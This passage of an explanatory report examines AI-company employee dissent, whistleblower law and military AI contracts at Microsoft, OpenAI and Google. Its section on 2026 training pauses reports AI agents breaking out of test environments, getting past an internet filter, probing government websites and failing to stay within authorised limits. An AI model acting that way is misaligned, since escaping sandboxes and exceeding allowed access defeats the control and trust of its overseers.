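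| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | Protection applies from August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Breaches of federal law on AI, security vulnerabilities, or a failure to respond to a specific danger | A bill, still pending in November 2026 |

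SB 53 forbids developers of the most powerful models from punishing a covered employee who reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. It does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people who qualify and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The safety engineer probably qualifies, because she tests models for risks, but the product managers who agree with her probably don't.

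Her subject fits the act less easily. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. It excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so if her customer is a federal agency acting within the law, the definition doesn't cover its use of the model, even if she finds that use troubling.

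The act gives her a better argument if the company has committed to the relevant safeguard. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If the company's framework requires usage logs, a sale without them could break the law, and she could report that. In effect, the act makes decoupling illegal for whatever the company chose to put in its framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. By the invented figures above, one fine would not be enough to stop a $4 million practice, but fines for ten violations might.

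SB 53 also directly changes some working routines by requiring large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report, and brief their directors and officers every quarter. The briefings could make it harder for a vice-president to suppress a report.

New York's legislators dropped a whistleblower section from an earlier draft of the RAISE Act. The state's older whistleblower law, section 740, is broader than SB 53 in some ways, because it covers any kind of job and protects people who refuse to take part in dangerous or unlawful activity. From January 2027, the RAISE Act will expand what staff can report under section 740 to include, for example, a company's failure to tell the state about a safety incident.

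European law gives employees the most freedom to choose whom they tell. They may go public if they have reported a breach and seen no proper action within about three months, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. An employer that then dismisses the employee must prove that it had another reason. But the AI Act does not apply to systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover many of the sales that AI staff have protested about.

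Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill would give people six years to bring a claim, according to The Legal 500, but it offers no reward for reporting. The fraud research suggests that rewards are one of the things that bring employees forward.

None of these laws protects ethical disagreement alone. If the engineer thinks it wrong to help an army choose targets but cannot point to a breach or a specific danger, most American employers can legally dismiss her for saying so. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that American law punishes workers who report to the wrong audience, and that protection should cover the warning whatever channel they use. That reform would help an engineer who took evidence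 of real danger to a journalist, but not one whose objection was purely moral.

### Jacob Coxon's warning

Some people leave first and then warn the public in general terms. They usually need no protection from dismissal, and their warnings give regulators nothing specific to investigate. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. He posted on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that AI developers sincerely thought their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

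Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his equity there would have vested, so he could say that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI. Under the exit terms OpenAI used before May 2024, someone who had signed and then accused the company of gambling with people's lives could have lost that equity. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign may therefore have reduced the financial risk of Coxon's warning.

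Coxon revealed no wrongdoing. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he rejects the label of whistleblower and says he was only repeating in public what researchers say in private. A hostile newsletter, Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, complains that the press treated his forecast as a disclosure. The newsletter is right on the facts, but outsiders did learn something about what insiders believe. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

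Within days, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and said Anthropic would give outside evaluators access to its systems, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Heads of rival companies agreed that development should slow. On 15 September, Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that senators were discussing whether to make AI developers prove that they take reasonable precautions. The New York City Council's speaker asked Coxon to testify as the council considered its own AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

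Much less became law. On 16 September, one senator's objection stopped a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI models (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Another Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). President Trump said existing powers were adequate. AI-related shares fell worldwide after the executives called for a slowdown, which suggests that investors may punish companies for caution, as they do for fraud.

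Coxon may not deserve all the credit for this, because other relevant events came first. Over the summer, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems, and both companies had already paused some evaluations. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) dates the FRONTIER Act to 23 July. This House bill would require safety plans, incident reports and outside reviews from developers of the largest models. Joe Benton, a member of Anthropic's safety team, had left in late August. Amodei could have been planning his proposals for weeks before he published them.

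Coxon also had help. The newsletter says that the Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before his first post, and that people from AI safety organisations shared the post within 15 minutes. It presents this as evidence of a campaign. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then took advice from friends and people in AI safety. Either way, his nearly unknown account probably would not have reached 100 million people without an organised group ready to share his message.

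Coxon's influence is clearest where people responded to him by name. Senator Chris Murphy replied to him directly the day after the posts, according to Mint's *'They want to slow down'*. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, although he had called for AI regulation before. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. These are statements, the shallowest level of change. Anthropic's promise to outside evaluators goes further, but it will affect deployment only if the evaluators can delay a release or their findings lead managers to delay one.

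Coxon was not asking for most of the bills. He told NBC News that Congress should let the leading companies regulate themselves while it worked out a longer-term framework, and that laws such as a kill-switch requirement would soon be outdated. By his standard, Amodei's proposals may have been a better result than anything the Senate was debating.

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Coxon had warned about such systems, but so had the senator behind the kill-switch bill and a congressman who answered Amodei's essay. The reported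 changes don't show whose warning Trahan had in mind.

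## Judging whether dissent caused a change

Suppose that a month after Thursday's review, the vice-president gives way and agrees to have a security-cleared inspector read every agency customer's usage logs once a quarter. In the same month, a hospital group asks how the company monitors its customers, a competitor publishes a similar rule, and the agency offers to let inspectors in. The company might have adopted the rule even if the safety engineer had kept quiet.

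Nobody can observe what a company would have done without the dissent, but employees and outsiders can still rule out some explanations for a change and judge how likely the others are.

### Five steps

The first step is to establish what the organisation was doing before the dissent, because it can announce an existing practice as a change. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, that 50 researchers announced in April 2018 because they were concerned that one of its centres was working with an arms company on autonomous weapons. KAIST soon said that it would not work on such weapons. If the centre had already started a weapons project, the boycott probably ended it. Otherwise, the boycott produced a clarification but didn't change anyone's work.

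Next, the observer should state which of the five levels of change they are claiming, because each level can have a different cause. The inspection rule is only a written rule until inspections begin. The company might have written it because of the hospital group's question, while people might follow it because of the engineer's reminders.

The third step is to list the rival causes and the traces each would have left. It helps to do this before looking at the evidence, because afterwards almost anything can seem to confirm a favourite explanation.

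| Possible cause of the inspection rule | What an observer would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The engineer's objection | No draft of the rule from before the review, and terms that match her proposal |
| The hospital group's question | Salespeople asking for a rule they can show to customers |
| The competitor's rule | Borrowed wording, and similar rules at companies where no employee objected |
| The agency's offer | Emails from the agency that predate the review |

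The fourth step is to look for evidence that fits one cause much better than the others. Political scientists call this process tracing, and they distinguish between hoop tests and smoking guns. A cause that fails a hoop test can be ruled out. For example, the engineer must have objected before the vice-president decided. Passing this test is only weak evidence that the objection caused the decision, because the hospital group also asked its question before he decided. A smoking gun is evidence that is hard to explain in any other way, such as an email in which the vice-president tells the lawyer to draft what the engineer proposed. Failing to find such an email doesn't show much, since most of them stay private.

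The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under the others. Suppose an observer gives the engineer's objection a 25 per cent chance of having been decisive, or odds of 1 to 3. He then learns that the rule copies her proposal for quarterly visits by a cleared inspector. He thinks a match that close had a 60 per cent chance of appearing if her objection was decisive and a 5 per cent chance if it wasn't. The match is 12 times more likely if her objection was decisive, so the odds rise to 12 to 3, or 80 per cent. A press release thanking staff for their input is much weaker evidence, because companies often publish those even when no objection was decisive. If the chance of one was 90 per cent with a decisive objection and 70 per cent without, it would raise his estimate only from 25 to 30 per cent.

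The last step is to compare cases. Anyone who studies only protests that preceded a change will conclude that protest works. The comparison also needs to include companies where staff objected and nothing changed, and companies where the practice changed without any known objection.

Even with perfect evidence, it may be impossible to divide the credit between the engineer and the hospital group. If the vice-president would have ignored either one alone, the rule depended on both, and asking what percentage each contributed makes no sense. If either would have been enough, the company would have adopted the rule without the engineer, though perhaps some months later.

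### What the catalogues count

Researchers have compiled two catalogues of protests by tech workers. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan searched news archives for collective actions and found more than 300 between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 25 directly involved AI, and ten of those opposed specific corporate contracts. The 25 ranged in size from the refusal by nine Google engineers to a letter with 5,000 signatures.

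Their table of the 25 AI actions lists the date, the employer, the number of people and the kind of worker, but has no column for the result. To calculate how often the ten contract protests succeeded, readers would have to trace each case separately.

Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, also counted acts by individuals, such as resignations and lawsuits, but only at Google and Microsoft. A search of American newspapers up to March 2025 returned 11,859 articles, in which Abdalla found 153 actions. Of these, 33 were anonymous leaks to the press, another 33 were petitions and other quiet internal protests, and 25 were lawsuits. The most common cause was pay, benefits and employment status, with 43 actions, while 22 were pro-Palestinian or anti-war.

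Both catalogues depend on what journalists chose to report. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan searched only in English, and 58 per cent of the actions they recorded took place at seven American companies. When Abdalla compared his list with theirs, only about 40 per cent of the actions overlapped. Their different definitions explain part of the gap, but each list probably misses many actions that the other would have included.

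Press archives can also overstate or understate how often dissent succeeds. Suppose that staff at a group of companies raise 100 objections. Ten reach the newspapers, and managers change course after three of those, so the success rate among reported cases is 30 per cent. If managers also changed course after 30 of the 90 unreported objections, the true rate is 33 per cent. If they did so after only two, it is 5 per cent.

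Explaining a trend in how often protests succeed is just as hard. Belfield attributes the successes of 2018 and 2019 to a shared culture among AI researchers and to their scarcity, which gave them bargaining power. If he is right, protests should work less well as AI staff become easier to replace. Abdalla finds that successes have become rarer, but he points to companies' growing readiness to punish activists and to contract clauses that prevent cancellation under pressure from workers. The decline fits both explanations. A researcher could distinguish them by checking whether protests by the scarcest specialists still succeed at companies that punish activists.

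Abdalla also asked current and former employees who had taken part in such actions to rate 37 tactics. He showed them four at a time, and they picked the most and the least effective. A tactic's score was the share of times they picked it as most effective, minus the share of times they picked it as least effective. They rated resigning in protest well above resigning quietly and thought it only slightly riskier, but resignation as a whole ranked in the lower half for impact. They thought strikes were effective but risky, and lawsuits and reports to regulators mostly ineffective. They rated organising colleagues highly, but only as middling when workers needed results quickly.

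These ratings are the perceptions of eight employees, only five of whom completed the full set of comparisons. Their answers were consistent, with a correlation of 0.92 between rankings from random halves of the data. This shows that they agreed about what works, but not that they were right, because Abdalla did not check the scores against what companies did. Someone who has given up a salary to resign publicly also has a reason to believe that the resignation achieved something.

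### Microsoft and the police, 2020

In June 2020, 250 Microsoft employees signed an email opposing the company's contract with the Seattle police. It said that everyone copied in had witnessed or suffered police violence against peaceful protesters. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced the company's restriction on facial recognition on 11 June, the same week the press reported the email. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan wrongly date the restriction to July.

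Smith said that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until the country had a national law governing it. He said it was not selling to them at the time, and in 2019 he had described turning down a Californian police agency that wanted the software for its officers' cars and cameras. So the pledge probably stopped no existing sales. It restricted future ones, and it did not clearly cover federal agencies. Documents released in the same month as the pledge showed that Microsoft had earlier tried to interest the Drug Enforcement Administration in its software.

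Microsoft's change also had strong possible causes other than employee dissent. A police officer had killed George Floyd in Minneapolis on 25 May, and protests had spread across the country. IBM said on 8 June that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and on 10 June Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year. By 11 June, Microsoft was the obvious company for reporters to ask about selling the technology to police.

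The content of the pledge also fits the outside pressure better than the email. The employees had objected to a customer, and Microsoft restricted a product. Critics of facial recognition had been asking for such a restriction since at least 2018, when the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*. They found that commercial systems, including those of Microsoft and IBM, misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women up to 34.7 per cent of the time, against at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. (Gebru was working at Microsoft's research laboratory when the paper appeared, so an insider did contribute, but through published research.)

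Nedzhvetskaya and Tan list no AI protest by IBM's staff, yet IBM acted before Microsoft and gave up more. In March 2019, researchers asked Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to the police, but it continued for another 15 months. Both cases suggest that the events of June 2020 determined the timing. Microsoft would very probably have made the same announcement that week even if its employees had written nothing.

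### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit, 2025

Staff have a better claim to credit for a change Microsoft announced on 25 September 2025, when Smith told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, had reported on 6 August that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe.

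Microsoft employees had been campaigning against the company's work for the Israeli military since 2024, under the name No Azure for Apartheid (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service). Abdalla mentions one of them, Joe Lopez, who interrupted a speech by the chief executive in 2025. Microsoft fired Lopez and several others. In May 2025 the company said it had reviewed the matter and found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

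Judging by the dates, the newspaper report was the more immediate cause. Microsoft had not withdrawn any service after more than a year of protest, but within ten days of the report it had hired an outside law firm to investigate. Smith said the investigation had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, and he thanked the newspaper. The argument about the customer had been a moral one, but Microsoft's terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so the report gave the company evidence that the customer was breaking its rules.

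But the effects of the press and the staff are hard to separate. The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with sources, including people at the company. If employees supplied some of this material, dissent helped produce the report as well as the protests, and whistleblowing had more effect than the public campaign. The campaign may also have contributed indirectly. Months of disruption had made the contract newsworthy, and protesters occupied Smith's office in late August while the investigation was under way.

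Google is a partial comparison. Its employees held sit-ins in 2024 over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract. Nobody had published comparable evidence that the customer was breaking Google's terms. Two companies are too few to settle this, but both cases fit the view that documentary evidence had more effect than protests. An employee who wants to stop a particular use of a system might therefore have more success by establishing whether it breaks the supplier's rules.

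Microsoft's decision applied to only one unit. The company kept its other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity, although the campaign wanted all of it to end. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved its data off Microsoft's servers within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's instead. Microsoft stopped providing services for a use it had prohibited, but the surveillance may have continued with little interruption.

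### OpenAI and the Pentagon, 2026

The Pentagon agreed on 27 February 2026 to use OpenAI's models on classified networks. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agreement came hours after President Trump ordered an end to the government's contracts with Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. OpenAI said its own agreement ruled out both uses.

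Three days later, OpenAI announced stricter terms. Accounts of the episode often credit several pressures together. For example, Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, lists staff dissent, customer boycotts and a senior employee's resignation, and says that Sam Altman "later" apologised and promised to renegotiate.

Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation fails the hoop test because she announced it on 7 March (Brettell, 2026, *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon*), five days after the new terms. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI responded by defending the agreement (Michigan Public, 2026, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*). It also disputed reports that she had led its robotics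 work, saying she was responsible for hardware and operations within that division (The Decoder, 2026, *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal*). She may have objected internally before the amendment, but any effect would then have come from voice rather than exit.

Other staff did object in time. Before OpenAI announced the deal, 96 employees had signed a letter asking its leaders to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing, according to Gizmodo. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, posted on the morning of Monday 2 March that he did not think the deal was worth it. KVIA reports that he posted before Altman's update that day. By then the two sides were probably close to agreeing the wording, so his post is better evidence of the mood inside OpenAI than of what caused the change.

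Customers reacted over the same weekend. On Saturday, removals of the ChatGPT app in the United States rose by 295 per cent from the day before, according to The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows*. Without knowing how many users left, nobody can tell how much revenue OpenAI stood to lose. Anthropic's Claude overtook ChatGPT as the top American app, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) puts the boycott at more than 1.5 million people, but that figure comes from an unverified AI-generated summary.

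Leaks and legal criticism may also have led OpenAI to amend its Pentagon contract. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* attributes the reversal mainly to leaks suggesting that OpenAI had pursued the deal while Anthropic was still negotiating. Lawyers and policy experts had meanwhile found a gap in the terms. Fortune (2026) explained on the day of the amendment that American agencies can legally buy people's location, browsing and financial data from brokers, which AI could combine into a detailed picture of someone's life.

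The amended terms address that gap. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes extracts from both versions. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)

| Subject | Terms published on 28 February | Terms announced on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
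| Data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | Covered, where the tracking is deliberate |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Not mentioned by name | Would need a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | Barred where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |
| Checks by OpenAI | Cloud only, with its own filters and cleared staff | No change |

The new wording met about half of the demands in the staff letter. The language Altman posted did not mention autonomous weapons (KQ2). The original clause on weapons stands, and it depends on Pentagon policy as well as law. OpenAI says its contract fixes those policies as they were at signing, and that a system running only in the cloud cannot power a fully autonomous weapon.

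The surveillance clause is tighter but still has loopholes. The digital-rights group EFF had criticised the word "unconstrained" in the first version as a vague term that protects one side from accountability. The new version bans only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. An analyst who searches purchased data for a foreign suspect and also collects data on thousands of Americans could argue that he did neither. The new clauses that OpenAI quoted do not include the exclusion of the NSA. OpenAI says the department "affirmed" that exclusion, which may carry less weight in a dispute. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled messages that week only raised more questions. KVIA reported that Jasmine Wang, who works on safety at OpenAI, publicly asked for independent lawyers to analyse the new language.

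The Pentagon may have given up very little. An official told Mills that the added wording showed the dispute had never been about mass surveillance. If the department had no plans for mass surveillance, the amendment restricts future officials more than present ones. Mills also reported that the two sides agreed to the new language without formally signing it at the time.

Staff dissent probably contributed to the amendment, though it is hard to say how much. Altman explained the new terms in a message to employees before sharing it publicly, admitting that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". That suggests he was worried about losing their trust. The revised language then won over at least one prominent OpenAI researcher, Noam Brown, who endorsed it. But the amendment's focus on purchased data matches the lawyers' criticism more closely than the staff letter, and customers were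 leaving at the same time.

The most useful missing fact is when Altman first asked the Pentagon to reopen the contract. If he asked on Saturday morning, before he could have seen the figures for app removals, staff and legal critics are the likelier causes, whereas a first request on Sunday evening would make customers likelier. Google faced a staff letter about its own Pentagon agreement that spring but no similar customer revolt, and it kept its terms. This suggests that customers were the cause, although the two companies differ in many other ways.

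### Pauses that nobody had to demand

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their own work more than employees were publicly known to have ever made them do. In August OpenAI said it had stopped part of its training of new models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies linked these measures to their models' break-ins that summer.

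In September, OpenAI went further and paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, such as web access. According to the Wall Street Journal, it also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These cases give a baseline for judging the effect of dissent. Jacob Coxon did not resign from Anthropic until 8 September, so he cannot have caused the August pauses. OpenAI's September pause followed his warning, but the timing alone does not show that he caused it, because OpenAI had responded to a security failure in much the same way a month earlier, before he had said anything in public. His warning could still have made the second pause longer or broader, but evidence for that would have to come from inside the company.

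A company's own explanation also needs checking. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, traced the September pause to an agent that got past an internet filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. Both accounts point to security failures, but the Associated Press account suggests a slower response, which would have left more time for employees or officials to press for the pause.

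The companies also gave up more by pausing than they did through the concessions in the other cases. Microsoft's pledge on facial recognition ruled out sales that the company said it was not making, and OpenAI kept the Pentagon as a customer under its amendment. The pauses delayed new models during a race with competitors. A security failure can expose a company to lawsuits and regulators whatever its staff think, and it gives executives evidence that they cannot dismiss as a difference of opinion. An employee who wants a pause may have her best chance in the days after an incident, if she has already written down what the company should stop and what it should fix before starting again.

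Employees must have played some part in the pauses. Someone at OpenAI had to notice that an agent had got past the filter, and someone had to decide that this was serious enough to stop the run. If an engineer argued for stopping it against a manager with a launch date to meet, and won, she changed what the company did that week, but neither catalogue's method would detect her influence.

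## Checking whether a change lasts: Google and military AI, 2018 to 2026

If the safety engineer's company adopts the inspection rule, she won't know for years whether it has changed how the company sells AI. A later vice-president could delete the rule, or keep it and sell a new product that it doesn't cover. Google's military work is a good case to study because employees won a change there in 2018 and journalists have reported on what became of it. This section follows how Google decides whether armed forces may use its AI, and on what terms.

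### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied AI that picked out objects in the footage. According to Fortune's *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (2018), Google described this as non-offensive work that flagged images. Nolan describes the analysis as part of the military's targeting. Both can be accurate, since an analyst who checks a flagged vehicle may then recommend a strike on it.

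Employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times published it on 4 April 2018. By 14 May, the number had risen to nearly 4,000, according to Gizmodo, which also reported that about a dozen employees were resigning.

On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Gizmodo reported that she said the backlash had been terrible for the company, which is unusually direct evidence that the protest caused the decision. Google also gave up expected revenue. Leaked emails showed that its sales staff expected the contract, worth about $15 million, to grow to as much as $250 million a year.

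Six days later Pichai published Google's AI Principles. They ruled out AI for weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". He added that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The employees had won a single decision and a written rule, but the rule was narrower than they had asked for. For example, an officer might use a language model both to write reports and to choose targets, and nobody would call injury the model's principal purpose.

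Other companies took over Google's work for the Pentagon. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that the data-analysis company Palantir now supplies a Maven system that helps military staff identify potential targets.

### Rebuilding the business, then removing the rule

Greene left in early 2019, and Thomas Kurian took over the cloud business. Google had already dropped its bid for JEDI, the Pentagon cloud contract that the Group of Nine had refused to build an air gap for. In December 2022, Google won a share of JEDI's successor, which The Next Web values at $9 billion. The contract was for computing services, so Google could accept it without breaking its AI principles.

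Google was also selling cloud services to the Israeli government under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract it shares with Amazon. On 16 April 2024, employees opposed to Nimbus held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied Kurian's office. Police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 people the next day and about 20 more within a week. It said it had confirmed that everyone it fired had taken part in the disruption, but the organisers said some had only been bystanders. After the sit-ins, Pichai told staff that the office was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

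A month later, about 200 DeepMind employees, or 5 per cent of the laboratory, signed an internal letter asking its leaders to cut off military users and set up a new body to keep them out. According to Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts*, four employees said they had received no meaningful response. Google said Nimbus was not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* quotes one signatory who called this statement "so specifically unspecific" that it left staff no better informed.

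On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for AI leadership, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). When Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, he obtained a promise that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes.

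The written rule lasted six years and eight months. Pichai was chief executive both when Google adopted it and when Google removed it, so a change of leader does not explain the reversal. Nobody outside management could have blocked the removal.

Google's AI then spread quickly through the Pentagon. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, an AI portal for its staff that ran on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. The portal had 80,000 daily users at launch and 1.5 million by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*).

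| Date | What Google did | Level of change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Decided not to renew Maven | Single decision | Ended one military use |
| June 2018 | Published the AI Principles | Written rule | Banned AI for weapons and some surveillance |
| December 2022 | Won a share of the Pentagon's cloud contract | Single decision | Rebuilt the defence business |
| April 2024 | Fired about 50 people after the Nimbus sit-ins | Incentives | Made protest riskier |
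| February 2025 | Removed the bans from its principles | Written rule | Reversed the rule of 2018 |
| December 2025 | Supplied Gemini for GenAI.mil | Working routine | Made military use of its AI an everyday matter |
| April 2026 | Agreed to classified use without a veto | Decision rights | Left the choice of lawful uses to the government |

Google rebuilt the business first and removed the rule afterwards, so anyone watching only the written rule would have noticed the change late.

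One change from 2018 that may have lasted is Google's formal review of sensitive projects, which it set up to apply its new principles. In 2026 Google stopped bidding for a military drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who resigned in June 2026, takes this as a sign that the review can sometimes stop a project. But he points out that reviewers cannot weigh the harms of a general agreement if they never learn what the customer does under it.

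### The agreement of April 2026

By early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which ended its military contracts and barred other Pentagon contractors from using its technology, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted lawful-use terms. OpenAI amended its agreement after heavy criticism.

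Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) observes that companies and officials were settling these questions in contract negotiations, not in legislatures. The companies' employees were therefore closer to the decisions than most politicians were.

On 27 April, Google signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Under its terms, Google does not intend the models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and they "should not be used for" either purpose without "appropriate human oversight and control". The weapons clause explicitly covers target selection. Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

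IBTimes UK writes that the contract "bars" both uses when they lack human oversight. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI read the contract differently in a post on X.

He wrote that "should not" differs from "shall not" and puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The clause also discourages these uses only when they lack "appropriate" human oversight, and Google has no right to decide what counts as appropriate.

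Bullock also reads the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that prevent the government from doing something lawful. This matters because, as Platformer points out, essentially no federal law governs military AI, and no statute addresses autonomous weapons.

Google has said that its military agreements include restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It told Business Insider that this agreement was an amendment to an existing contract. Judging by the published wording, Google's critics have the better case, but lawyers outside the company have worked from excerpts, and other clauses might give Google more control. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Nolan that the terms looked "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's. Bullock cautioned that less of OpenAI's contract is public, so its unpublished clauses could undermine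 its assurances.

### A letter with 600 signatures

On the day Google signed, employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. The Next Web reported more than 580 signatures, and News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon* reported more than 600. A DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously said there were about 1,000 by early May. The signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents.

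The signers argued that Google could be sure of staying out of harmful uses only by refusing all classified work, because on a classified network it could neither know about such uses nor stop them. The safety engineer's sale without logs raised the same problem. Unlike her proposal for a cleared inspector, their demand gave Pichai nothing to negotiate. Turner signed the letter although he thought refusing all classified work was the wrong place to draw the line.

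The letter came too late to influence most of the negotiations, and Google did not change the agreement afterwards. In an internal memo, it told staff that it "proudly" works with the American military and planned to continue. On the day of the signing, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, had written in a staff newsletter that the company supported the "consensus" on lawful use of AI, but he did not mention that a deal was coming.

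### Turner's plan for one executive

Turner had spent months trying to influence the decision in a different way. He describes this in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026) and, at greater length, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Both essays give his account of private conversations, and most of the other people involved in them have not published theirs.

He began in January 2026, after federal agents killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the Department of Homeland Security. He believed Google's executives had prepared for petitions, sit-ins and strikes, and would not care if 100 ordinary engineers quit. Because AI projects depend on a few people who are hard to replace, he thought ten of them might be enough, or even one.

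Turner chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project. In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner reasoned that Dean would have to leave if Google agreed to unrestricted military use, and that threatening to leave might persuade Pichai.

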